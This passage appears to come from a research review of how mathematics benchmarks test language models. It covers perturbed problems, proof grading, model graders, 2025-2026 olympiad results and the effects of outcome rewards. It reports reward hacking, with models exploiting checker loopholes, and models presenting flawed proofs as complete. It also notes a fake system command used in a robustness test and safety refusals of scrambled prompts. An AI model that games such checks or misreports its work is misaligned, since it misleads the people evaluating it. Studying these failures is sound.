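These models scored the same or only slightly lower on the simple versions, whereas Functional MATH had found steep drops. One exception was MetaMath-13B, an older specialised model. It solved 32% of the originals from the training part but only 7% of their simple versions, so most of its success on that part depended on the particular problems it had practised. It solved only 5% of the originals from the test part.

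The hard versions lowered every model's score. Huang and colleagues reviewed by hand 20 cases in which a model got the hard version of a problem wrong but an easier version right. They estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memorisation, meaning that the model ignored the changed condition or used the old method without checking that it still applied. The sample is too small to show that one model is more prone to these errors than the other. If the 40% held for all 60 hard problems that o1-mini missed, eliminating the memorisation errors would raise its score from 78% to about 87%, still short of its 94% on the originals.

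Some of these errors are closer to careless reading than to bad mathematics. In one original problem, the task is to find all integers n that satisfy an equation, and in its hard version, the task is to find the smallest. On a quarter of its attempts at the hard version, o1-mini gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only 10.

Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution before giving it the altered problem. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected many errors but introduced almost as many new ones, and the net gain was below 5% for most models. Models seem to learn a method from a worked example more reliably than they learn when to use it.

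### Is the altered problem simply harder?

One objection to MATH-Perturb is that a good student would also do worse on the hard versions, because the annotators deliberately made them harder. Huang and colleagues say that the lower scores indicate greater difficulty. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) provides a little independent evidence that the hard versions are more difficult. In that paper, a program that predicts how often a small Qwen model will solve a problem rated the hard version as harder in most pairs.

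Suppose the hard versions differ from the originals only in difficulty, which divides every model's odds of success by 3.5. The formula from the theory of testing, applied to the scores on the originals, then predicts scores on the hard versions of 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 37% for GPT-4o and 14% for Llama. The actual scores were 78%, 39% and 10%, and the prediction is within five points for all six models in the table. Difficulty alone could therefore account for nearly the whole pattern of scores. The drop by itself is not evidence of memorisation, so the case for memorisation rests on the inspection of errors, where a model gives an answer that would be right for a different problem from the one it was given.

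Other studies try to hold difficulty fixed. Human quantiles control for the difficulty of new contests, at least for people. Templates keep the steps the same, but new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so it becomes unclear whether a model failed at reasoning or at calculation. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* and avoid it by leaving the mathematics unchanged.

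One test scrambles the text of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 reversible ways. One reverses the order of the words, another interleaves two problems word by word, and a third writes the text into a grid to be read in a zigzag. The prompt explains the rule wherever the model needs one, and a person could undo any of the changes with pen and paper. The numbers, the logic and the answer stay the same.

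This solves one problem but creates another, because the model now has to decode the text before it can start on the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues partly avoided this in a second experiment, where models solved several ordinary, unscrambled problems in a row and only the last one counted. All the open-weight models they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone. Neither difficulty nor decoding can explain that drop. A long research argument also requires a model to keep reasoning after pages of earlier work.

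### Results from 2026

The gaps have shrunk a great deal for the leading models. On the scrambled AIME problems, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Most of the open-weight models lost far more, including Nemotron-7B (53%) and Qwen3-30B (47%). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the prompts, which its safety filters may have misclassified as attacks. Some of the losses clearly come from difficulty reading the scrambled text. Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the zigzag ran along the rows, but 65% when it ran down the columns.

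However, the small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini do not rule out contamination, because once a model has unscrambled a problem, it can recall a memorised answer to the original as easily as before. The experiment tests only how much a model depends on familiar wording.

Small models can be sensitive to wording. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that three widely used open-weight models changed their answers to between 28.8% and 45.1% of grade-school problems after trivial edits, such as changing a name or writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". A changed answer can be a correction, so accuracy may have fallen by less, but a solver that understood these problems would hardly ever change its answer.

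Golsefid's August 2026 study measures how much disturbance it takes to make a model fail. Golsefid expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests in seven families. Six families keep the correct answer but alter the problem's wording, spelling, layout, irrelevant details, length, or accompanying instructions. Each of these six has five levels of severity, and a model collapses at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. In the seventh family, the question has no answer, and the model should say so.

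The study tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and the small Phi-4-mini. The stronger models coped well with changes to wording, spelling and layout. GPT-4o mini did very badly with irrelevant or excess context, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily. All four did very badly when the problem came with contradictory instructions, such as a fake system command, but that reflects which instructions a model follows more than its arithmetic. All four were well behind the frontier by August 2026, so the best current models are probably no more fragile than these.

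Neither Golsefid nor Golikov and colleagues tested the leading models of 2026 on the hard versions from MATH-Perturb. The evidence that the gaps have closed therefore covers only changes that do not affect the solution method. It is less certain whether current models still use an old method when a changed condition calls for a new one, though their results on new contests make it unlikely that they do so often.

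### How far these tests reach

Memorised answers can no longer explain much of the leading models' contest scores. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 editions of AIME and HMMT, so its score on older editions could be at most three points higher, even if it had memorised every answer. Contamination is still a serious problem for judging small models and for research that uses MATH-500 to compare training methods.

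Testing models on new contests cannot rule out a broader familiarity with the known techniques that contest problems call for. Balunovic and colleagues found that models rank in much the same order on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, with correlations above 0.8. They take this as a sign that results on one contest generalise to similar ones. But the rankings would also agree if all three contests measured a skill peculiar to contests, and testing on more contests would not show whether the skill is broader.

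Scores also don't show how a model arrives at its answers. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) invites researchers to examine the models themselves to determine whether success on a hard problem reflects a stable mechanism or a brittle strategy that fails when the problem changes. In a related experiment, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests whether models can still solve problems they reliably solve once those problems are rewritten. Whenever two models were tested on the same problem, either both were robust to the rewriting or neither was. The sample was only 36 problems, but the result suggests that different models use the same shortcuts on some problems.

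In that experiment, the rewrites that added a contradictory premise decided most of the outcomes. Golsefid found something similar with grade-school problems. The four models reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing, but all tended to calculate an answer anyway when a question rested on an impossible premise. This habit never lowers a contest score, because contest problems all make sense, but it can cause errors in research.

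## Grading the written proof instead of the final answer

A model that finds the right answer to a new problem cannot have memorised it, but it may have guessed it. Someone has to read the solution to check whether the model derived the answer. Researchers who read models' solutions in early 2025 found that half or more of the correct answers came with arguments a contest jury would reject. By July 2026 several models were earning full marks for written proofs at the IMO, although the quality of the grading varied widely.

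### What a grader looks for

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, illustrate the difference with a short problem. The task is to find all functions f on the real numbers such that f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y) for all x and y. A model tries simple forms, notices that f(x) = kx works for any constant k, and stops there. Its answer is correct, but it has not shown that no other function works, and that is the hard part. The missing argument takes three steps:

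1. Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x f(x), so the equation becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²). It follows that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b.
2. Now expand f((x + 1)²) in two ways. It equals (x + 1) f(x + 1), which is (x + 1)(f(x) + f(1)). It also equals f(x²) + 2f(x) + f(1), which is x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1).
3. Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling leaves f(x) = x f(1), so f has the form kx.

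A program that compares only final answers gives a correct guess the same credit as a full proof. A contest grader would give the proof seven points out of seven and the guess perhaps one.

IMO graders, called coordinators, work from a confidential mark scheme for each problem and agree on each contestant's mark with the leaders of the contestant's team, as *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes. Researchers who grade models follow a similar procedure. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) publishes no mark schemes, so for *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote their own from solutions on a problem-solving forum that they had checked for correctness. Two judges then marked every proof separately.

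Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to grade instead. The model typically receives the problem, the mark scheme, a reference solution and the proof, and returns a mark with reasons. Software can check a proof written in Lean without a grader, but Petrov and colleagues object that it can reject a mostly sound argument because of a minor slip.

### Correct answers without valid arguments

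Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, compared the correctness of final answers with the correctness of the written reasoning on 146 contest problems. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open-weight models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Graduate students with contest experience checked every step against official solutions, and each annotation went through three rounds of review by different people.

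| Source of the problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of forum problems | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%, so about half of their correct answers had a valid argument behind them. None of their correct answers to the IMO problems had one.

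A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so a solution with one missing justification failed just as a hopeless one did. An IMO coordinator might deduct a single point for the same omission. The 39.7% figure therefore understates how much good mathematics the solutions contained, and the gap between answers and understanding was probably smaller than it looks.

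Models did equally badly on harder problems, even under a more lenient grading scheme. Mahdavi and colleagues used the 455 problems on the IMO shortlists from 2009 to 2023. Each year's contest is chosen from a shortlist of 26 to 35 problems. Seven evaluators, who were former olympiad medallists or had doctoral training, marked solutions as correct, partially correct or incorrect, where "incorrect" meant that a solution contained nothing useful beyond trivialities. Depending on the model, between 89% and 100% of its solutions were marked incorrect, even though the problems and their solutions had been online for years.

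On the shortlist problems that have a definite answer, DeepSeek-R1 got 63.2% right, but none of those answers came with a fully correct solution. For o3-mini, 48.3% of the answers were right, and 14.3% of those had a correct solution. The share of right answers with a correct solution was 12.5% for o1 and zero for the other two models.

These percentages are based on very few cases. Two correct solutions among 14 right final answers would give o3-mini's figure, and one among eight would give o1's. Each model also seems to have attempted only some of the 455 problems, since the evaluators marked 3.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions correct and no whole number out of 455 gives that percentage. The study is good evidence that valid solutions were rare, but it can't be used to rank the models.

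Both groups sorted the errors by type, and guessing is prominent in both lists. Mahdavi and colleagues distinguish proof by example, where a model checks a few cases and states a general rule, from solution by trial and error, where it finds values that work but gives no reason to exclude others. The most common fault in four of their five models was inventing false facts, such as nonexistent theorems. They suspect that rewarding models only for their final answers encourages this.

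Another shortcut is to assume symmetry without justification. Sun and colleagues describe a model that did this in an olympiad problem and answered 3081, when the correct answer was 2625. Such a habit can persist because the assumption sometimes gives the right answer. For example, let x, y and z be non-negative numbers that add up to 3. Their product is largest when all three equal 1, so a solver who assumes they are equal gets the right maximum, 1. For the expression xy(x + y) + yz(y + z) + zx(z + x), the same assumption gives 6, but x = y = 1.5 and z = 0 gives 6.75. Grading only the final answer rewards the unjustified assumption for the product and penalises it for the second expression, while a proof grader would mark it down in both cases.

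Flawed solutions can also end up in training data. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning, which developers use for training, contain flaws. But their results list 57.7% (30 of 52) as the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning, so they may have reversed the figure. If so, about two in five would still be flawed.

### The 2025 USAMO

The USAMO is a contest of six proof problems for students who have done well on exams such as the AIME. Petrov and colleagues ran their first models on the 2025 problems within hours of the release, so those models could not have memorised the solutions. Each model attempted every problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

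DeepSeek-R1 did best of the six models in the first round, averaging 2.0 points out of 42, just under 5%. Five more models were tested later, and four of them did better: an updated DeepSeek-R1 earned 12.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. Nearly all their points came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. The leading models of the time matched top human contestants on the AIME.

Problem 5 shows how they could do so well on one contest and so badly on the other. It asks for all positive integers k such that

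(1/(n + 1)) · (C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ)

is an integer for every positive integer n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer exactly when k is even. A solver who tries that one case has already ruled out every odd k and can guess the answer, which is all even k. An AIME-style question would stop there. What remains is to prove that each even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem.

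One of them, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a boxed answer. Many models also boxed an answer on problems that did not call for one.

The most common errors were logical, such as an unjustified leap or a crucial step dismissed as trivial. Models also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy on all four attempts. Their arithmetic and algebra were mostly correct, so the weakness was not in long calculations, the part of contest mathematics that checking final answers tests best.

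The models almost always presented their failed proofs as complete, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them in research. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 reported that it had no rigorous solution. A human contestant who fails usually knows it. A mathematician can work with a colleague who solves one problem in five and says which one. But if a model presents five proofs as complete and four contain hidden errors, checking them may take longer than writing new ones.

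### Models as graders

If models could not recognise their own bad proofs, they were unlikely to grade other models' proofs well. Petrov and colleagues tested this by having three models grade proofs using the mark scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. The table compares their marks out of 42 with the human judges' marks for some of the 11 models.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader |
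|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

The worst inflation, a factor of about 22, occurred when o3-mini graded its own proofs. It also misranked the 11 models, placing QwQ first, perhaps because QwQ's solutions were simple and easy to follow. The best grader, o4-mini, still doubled the average mark and, relative to the other models, gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than the human marks warranted. Hiding the author's name may not remove this bias, because a model can favour proofs written in a style like its own.

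Guo and colleagues tried to improve model graders by having them check solutions one step at a time. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions that a grader catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. Step-by-step checking raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 75.9% to 83.4%. But when most solutions are flawed, a grader can get a high F1 score by rejecting everything. On the 146 answer problems, where 60% of the solutions were unsound, such a grader would score 75%. The unaided grader may therefore have been little better than one that rejects every solution, though the comparison is rough because the full test also included 58 proof problems.

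How far one can trust a model's verdict on a proof also depends on what share of the proofs it grades are valid. Consider a grader that accepts 97% of valid proofs and 30% of flawed ones. If only 5% of the proofs are valid, as with the weaker models of early 2025, about 85% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. If 98% are valid, fewer than 1% of the accepted proofs are wrong, and the main problem becomes wrongful rejection, since about two-thirds of the proofs it rejects are valid. The grader's acceptances would therefore be much more reliable in 2026 than in early 2025, even if the grader itself had not improved.

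Graders have improved too. Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built the IMO-Bench olympiad benchmarks, found that a grader based on Gemini agreed well with human experts. They released 1,000 human marks so that others could test their own graders. That result depends on detailed marking guidelines for each problem, which are hard to write. Dekoninck and colleagues had to revise most of their mark schemes for the 2026 USAMO by hand. Even then, small ambiguities in the wording often misled the model judges and caused many of the disagreements with human marks.

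A common safeguard is a panel of models from different companies. If three judges each accept 30% of flawed proofs, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept a flawed proof only 2.7% of the time. If all three miss the same subtle errors, the panel is no better than one judge. Requiring unanimity also means rejecting more valid proofs. Three judges that each accept 97% of valid proofs would, if independent, unanimously accept only 91%.

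### From 5% to 98%

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's unreleased models reached their 35 points at the IMO only four months after the 2025 USAMO. Willison notes that only 6 of the 630 human contestants completely solved the one problem that both models failed. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs. Three former IMO medallists independently marked OpenAI's, according to *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), a thread in the Lean community's chat archive. OpenAI also posted its proofs online, so any mathematician could check them for errors.

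Official marking establishes whether a proof is valid, but little else. In Scientific American, Riehl quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing used, whether humans helped or whether the results could be reproduced. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal agreement governed the companies' participation in 2025. The IMO publishes a contestant's mark even when it is zero, but a company can withhold a bad result unless it has to commit itself beforehand, so the announced scores may leave out poor results.

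OpenAI's medal may be better evidence of transfer than DeepMind's. OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the IMO, although nobody outside the company could check this. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes DeepMind as saying it gave its model good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach IMO questions.

Publicly available models were far behind. Balunovic and colleagues found that none reached 40% on the same six problems, and Grok 4 got 11.9%. Yet Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had argued in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many USAMO problems and that small improvements might be enough. In his view, Google's model realised that potential at the IMO. His argument fits the errors reported in *Proof or Bluff?*, where models often calculated correctly but skipped the justification. A model can gain many points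 without any new ideas if it learns to write out the steps it used to call trivial.

IMO-Bench shows that in 2025, comparing only final answers hid large differences in how well models wrote proofs. The benchmark has 400 olympiad problems with short answers and a separate set of proof problems, divided into a basic and an advanced part. Google's gold-medal model scored 80.0% on the short answers, 6.9 points ahead of the best model from any other company. On the advanced proofs, its lead grew to 42.4 points, with a score of 65.7% against about 23% for the best competitor.

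The advanced proofs remained hard for most models well into 2026. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists 91.9% in March for Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics research agent, but only 35.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-Math-V2 scored 99% on the basic part and 61.9% on the advanced part, and an attempt to reproduce the advanced score gave 57.7%. Graders vary between entries, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Thinking is much too large to attribute to grading alone, and part of it probably comes from an agent's ability to check and revise its drafts.

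The 2026 USAMO is the best comparison with 2025, because the contest has the same format and some of the same researchers graded both. Dekoninck and colleagues first had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every proof in a standard format, so that style would not affect the grading. A jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the proofs, and the researchers reviewed every solution by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, losing less than one point out of 42 on average.

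This method has two weaknesses. A model that rewrites a proof might repair a gap in it, even when told not to change the mathematics. The human reviewers also saw the jury's explanations, which saves time but could lead them to overlook an error that the jury had missed. Neither weakness is likely to explain more than a small part of the rise from 5% to 98%. The human review makes this score more trustworthy than most scores from the IMO two months after the study appeared.

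### Perfect scores at the 2026 IMO

Seven of the 666 contestants at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai earned all 42 points, and a gold medal required 29. Several AI systems also scored 42, but under very different conditions.

| System | Score | Who graded the proofs | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | One official submission |
| Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Huawei announced the score | Not stated |
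| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | A panel of three models, plus human experts for one solution per problem | Four per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 42 | Two models, with a third to settle disagreements (Cline) | Best of several per problem |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 41 | As for GPT-5.6 Sol | Best of several per problem |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 42 | Das announced the score | Not stated |
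| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 35 | As for GPT-5.6 Sol | Best of several per problem |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | As for GPT-5.6 Sol | Best of several per problem |

RedNote's result has the strongest official backing. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the organisers graded its solutions. The Standard attributes the claim of Huawei's perfect score to Huawei itself, and the account of official grading only to RedNote. Chen reported that RedNote's model was the lightest in its family, so enormous size was not essential.

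Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes in unusual detail how the company tested its own model. The model worked without tools or a harness and wrote four solutions to each problem. A model drafted the mark schemes, and Anthropic checked them against public solutions. A solution counted as correct only if Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview all accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts graded the first solution to each problem and gave every one full marks.

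Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models. This would be a serious flaw if a majority had been enough, but the panel had to be unanimous, so Gemini could have blocked any proof. The human experts' marks on six solutions matter more. Anthropic fixed in advance which solutions the experts would see, so it could not pick the best ones, and those six alone justify the score of 42. The evidence for the other 18 solutions is weaker. Even if the panel wrongly accepted a third of such solutions, a check of six would have a 9% chance of finding no errors.

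The model's training data ended in May and the contest took place in mid-July, so the model had not seen the problems in training. One of the 24 solutions ran out of space, and the model had to try again at a lower effort setting. A contestant doesn't get that second attempt, but it hardly affects the result.

The unofficial tests are harder to interpret. The Standard reported that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, had announced on LinkedIn that Kimi K3 and three American systems all scored 42, but the report gave no grading method. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by the coding-tool maker Cline, Kimi K3 scored 35. It solved four problems completely but received only 4 points on Problem 2 and 3 on Problem 6. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without being told who wrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders had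 a reference that included Lean solutions to compare the proofs against.

Kimi probably didn't score lower in Cline's test just because of the number of attempts, since Cline already took the best score from several attempts at each problem. The difference might come from different prompts, effort settings or software, or from a more lenient grader in Das's test. We can't tell without Das's proofs and marks. Cline's score of 35 has a documented basis, but Das's 42 should count for little until somebody publishes the grading.

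Taking the best of several attempts also raises Cline's scores above those of a typical run, just as pass@k rises with k. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the gold threshold by one point this way, so a user who ran it once on each problem would probably get a score below gold. Its advertised cost of 12 cents covers only the best run, not the attempts Cline discarded.

By Cline's marks, seven of the eight models solved Problems 1, 4 and 5 completely, while the eighth, the small Qwen 3.6 35B, solved only Problem 1. Apart from Qwen and Kimi K3, the four open-weight models received between 0 and 4 points on each of Problems 2, 3 and 6. Marks of 2 to 4 mean that a model made progress but did not finish the argument, and a final-answer check would have recorded such an attempt only as right or wrong. Human contestants also struggled with these three problems, on which the median marks were 1, 0 and 0.

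### Beyond the mark scheme

The leading models now write valid proofs for contest problems as reliably as they find correct answers. This is a limited but useful kind of transfer. It shows that their olympiad success isn't just lucky guessing and that they can produce the sort of arguments mathematicians need. But contests never require a model to choose a question or abandon a false conjecture, so even perfect scores don't measure those skills.

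Grading also becomes less reliable outside contests. Every panel described here had a mark scheme or reference solution, which was possible only because someone had already solved the problem. A grader of new research has neither and must decide whether an unfamiliar lemma is true, in an argument that may run to dozens of pages instead of two or three.

It will also receive a larger share of bad proofs. Suppose 18% of a model's attempts are valid, about the rate at which GPT-5.5 found research proofs on TCSAlgBench. Of the proofs accepted by the hypothetical grader that passes 30% of flawed ones, about 58% would be flawed. If it passed only 5% of flawed proofs, almost one in five accepted proofs would still be flawed. A panel that looks flawless on the IMO has had few chances to accept a bad proof, because almost every proof it grades there is valid.

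## How checkable answers shape benchmarks and training

Even a modest training run produces far more solutions than people can grade. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) put a model named SU-01 through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 205,000 solutions. Developers therefore rely mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. This requirement affects which problems get into benchmarks and training sets and what a model learns from them.

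### Which problems drop out

A proof problem has no final answer that a benchmark can store and check against. Sometimes a benchmark writer can rewrite the problem so that it has one. For example, a problem that asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can be changed to ask for the sum of the first 50, which is 2,500. But a solver can then add the numbers without proving the general result. Other theorems, such as the one that there are infinitely many primes, leave nothing to compute.

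Counterexamples often don't suit benchmarks that check for a single answer, because a false claim can have many of them. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. It fails at n = 40, where the value is 41², and again at n = 41, where it is 41 × 43. An answer key that lists only 40 would mark 41 wrong. A problem setter could ask for the smallest counterexample, but any counterexample refutes the claim. A short program could test any number the model proposes here, but in research, verifying a counterexample may require its own proof.

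Benchmarks and training that rely on checkable answers leave out definitions and conjectures. These cannot be graded against a stored answer because their value depends on what people later prove with them.

Even a unique answer has to be in a form that software recognises. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. Rule-based programs that compare mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Short whole numbers, like the answers on the AIME, are the safest to check, so benchmark authors have a reason to prefer problems with such answers.

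The same constraint applies to computer-generated problems. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 templates that a program uses to generate problems and their answers. Depending on the template, the program computes the answer by listing every case, scanning a grid for the points where two graphs cross, or counting the polygons in an image. The researchers say the need for computable answers strongly influenced their choice of templates, especially in geometry.

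Li and colleagues sorted their training problems into 8,967 whose answers a program could reliably check and 16,287 whose answers it couldn't. An outcome reward could therefore be used on just over a third of the collection. The researchers had deliberately added proof problems and removed those that were too easy or too hard for their model, so this share doesn't represent mathematics problems in general. Still, it shows how much good training material goes unused when nobody can grade proofs.

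If a model is trained only on problems with checkable answers, every problem it sees in training has a definite and fairly compact answer, so a calculation that ends in a page-long formula is probably wrong. Researchers usually don't have this hint, because they don't know in advance whether their problem has such an answer.

### A toy model of outcome rewards

Suppose a model has two ways to attack a problem. With probability s it uses a sound method, which gives the right answer with probability a. Otherwise it takes a shortcut, such as extending a pattern from small cases, which gives the right answer with probability g. If every right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

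R = s·a + (1 − s)·g

Training does not set s directly. It changes the model's parameters, which a single number z can stand for here, with s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As z grows, s changes at the rate s(1 − s), and as s grows, R changes at the rate a − g. The push that training gives to z is therefore

dR/dz = s(1 − s)(a − g)

Whether training makes the sound method more or less common depends only on whether it finds the right answer more often than the shortcut does. Suppose the model uses each method half the time. The sound method succeeds on 50% of the problems, perhaps because long derivations often contain a slip, while the shortcut succeeds on 70%. The push on the sound method is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.05, so training makes it rarer. Correct answers from the sound method make up 25% of all attempts and those from the shortcut 35%, so only about 42% of the rewarded solutions are sound.

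Training on checkable answers can raise a model's score while making its reasoning worse. Suppose a model uses a sound method on half of its attempts and an unsound one on the rest, and that the sound method gives the correct answer 50% of the time and the unsound one 70%. A developer keeps the solutions with correct final answers, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds that the model uses the sound method by 5/7. After five rounds, the model uses the sound method 16% of the time, and its accuracy has risen from 60% to 67%.

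Benchmark designers can influence g by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess. If the shortcut works only 10% of the time, the push becomes +0.1, and 83% of the rewarded solutions are sound. The AIME's answer format stops blind guessing, but a solver can still find an answer by spotting a pattern in small cases.

Rewarding valid proofs can reverse the sign even when the problems stay the same. The table assumes that the sound method yields a valid proof whenever it reaches the right answer and that the shortcut never yields one. It keeps s = 0.5, a = 0.5 and g = 0.7. Its last two rows use the hypothetical grader from the discussion of model judges, which accepts 97% of valid proofs and 30% of flawed ones.

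| What earns the reward | Average reward, sound method | Average reward, shortcut | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.050 |
| Valid proof, perfect grader | 0.50 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Valid proof, imperfect grader | 0.635 | 0.30 | +0.084 |
| Same grader, but the shortcut fools it 70% of the time | 0.635 | 0.70 | −0.016 |

Training with an imperfect grader still moves the model in the right direction as long as the grader's errors are random. Random errors only weaken the training signal, multiplying it by the share of valid proofs the grader accepts minus the share of flawed proofs it accepts, which is 0.67 here. Gupta and Joshi call this factor J and find it in several analyses of noisy rewards. In the last row, the model produces a kind of flawed proof that the grader tends to accept, so training favours the shortcut again.

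Experiments in their survey support this distinction. In one, the check wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's success rate on the real task ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean check. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it at the start, roughly in line with the formula. Random errors did far less harm. With the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions.

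The toy model holds a and g fixed, but practice can raise a by making a model's derivations more reliable. If a rises above g, the same outcome reward starts to favour the sound method.

### Shortcuts in trained models

About half of the correct answers that Guo and colleagues audited in *Right Is Not Enough* had sound reasoning behind them, close to the 42% in the toy example. Although the title refers to the pitfalls of outcome supervision in training, the study trained no models. It examined two finished models without comparing them to any trained another way, so it shows that shortcuts survive outcome rewards but can't show that the rewards made them more common. Half of the rewarded solutions can be unsound even when training favours the sound method. This happens, for example, if a third of attempts use the sound method (s = 1/3) and it gives the correct answer 80% of the time (a =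 0.8), compared with 40% for unsound methods (g = 0.4).

A logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe comes closer to showing this. The task was to find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. From about step 250 of training, the reward and the real success rate diverged. With a checker that lacked this loophole, the two stayed almost equal.

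### Training with random rewards

If a coin toss decides the reward, both methods earn the same on average, so a − g is zero and the toy model predicts no learning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains anyway in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, with five different rewards.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
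|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed expression, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The weak and spurious rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the spurious rewards or got worse.

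The researchers traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its argument without running it. Before training, the model did this on 65% of MATH-500 problems and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code about 90% of the time or more. If both accuracies had stayed the same, writing code on 90% of problems would have raised the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and writing it on all of them would have raised it to 60.9%. The increase in code reasoning alone therefore explains at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards.

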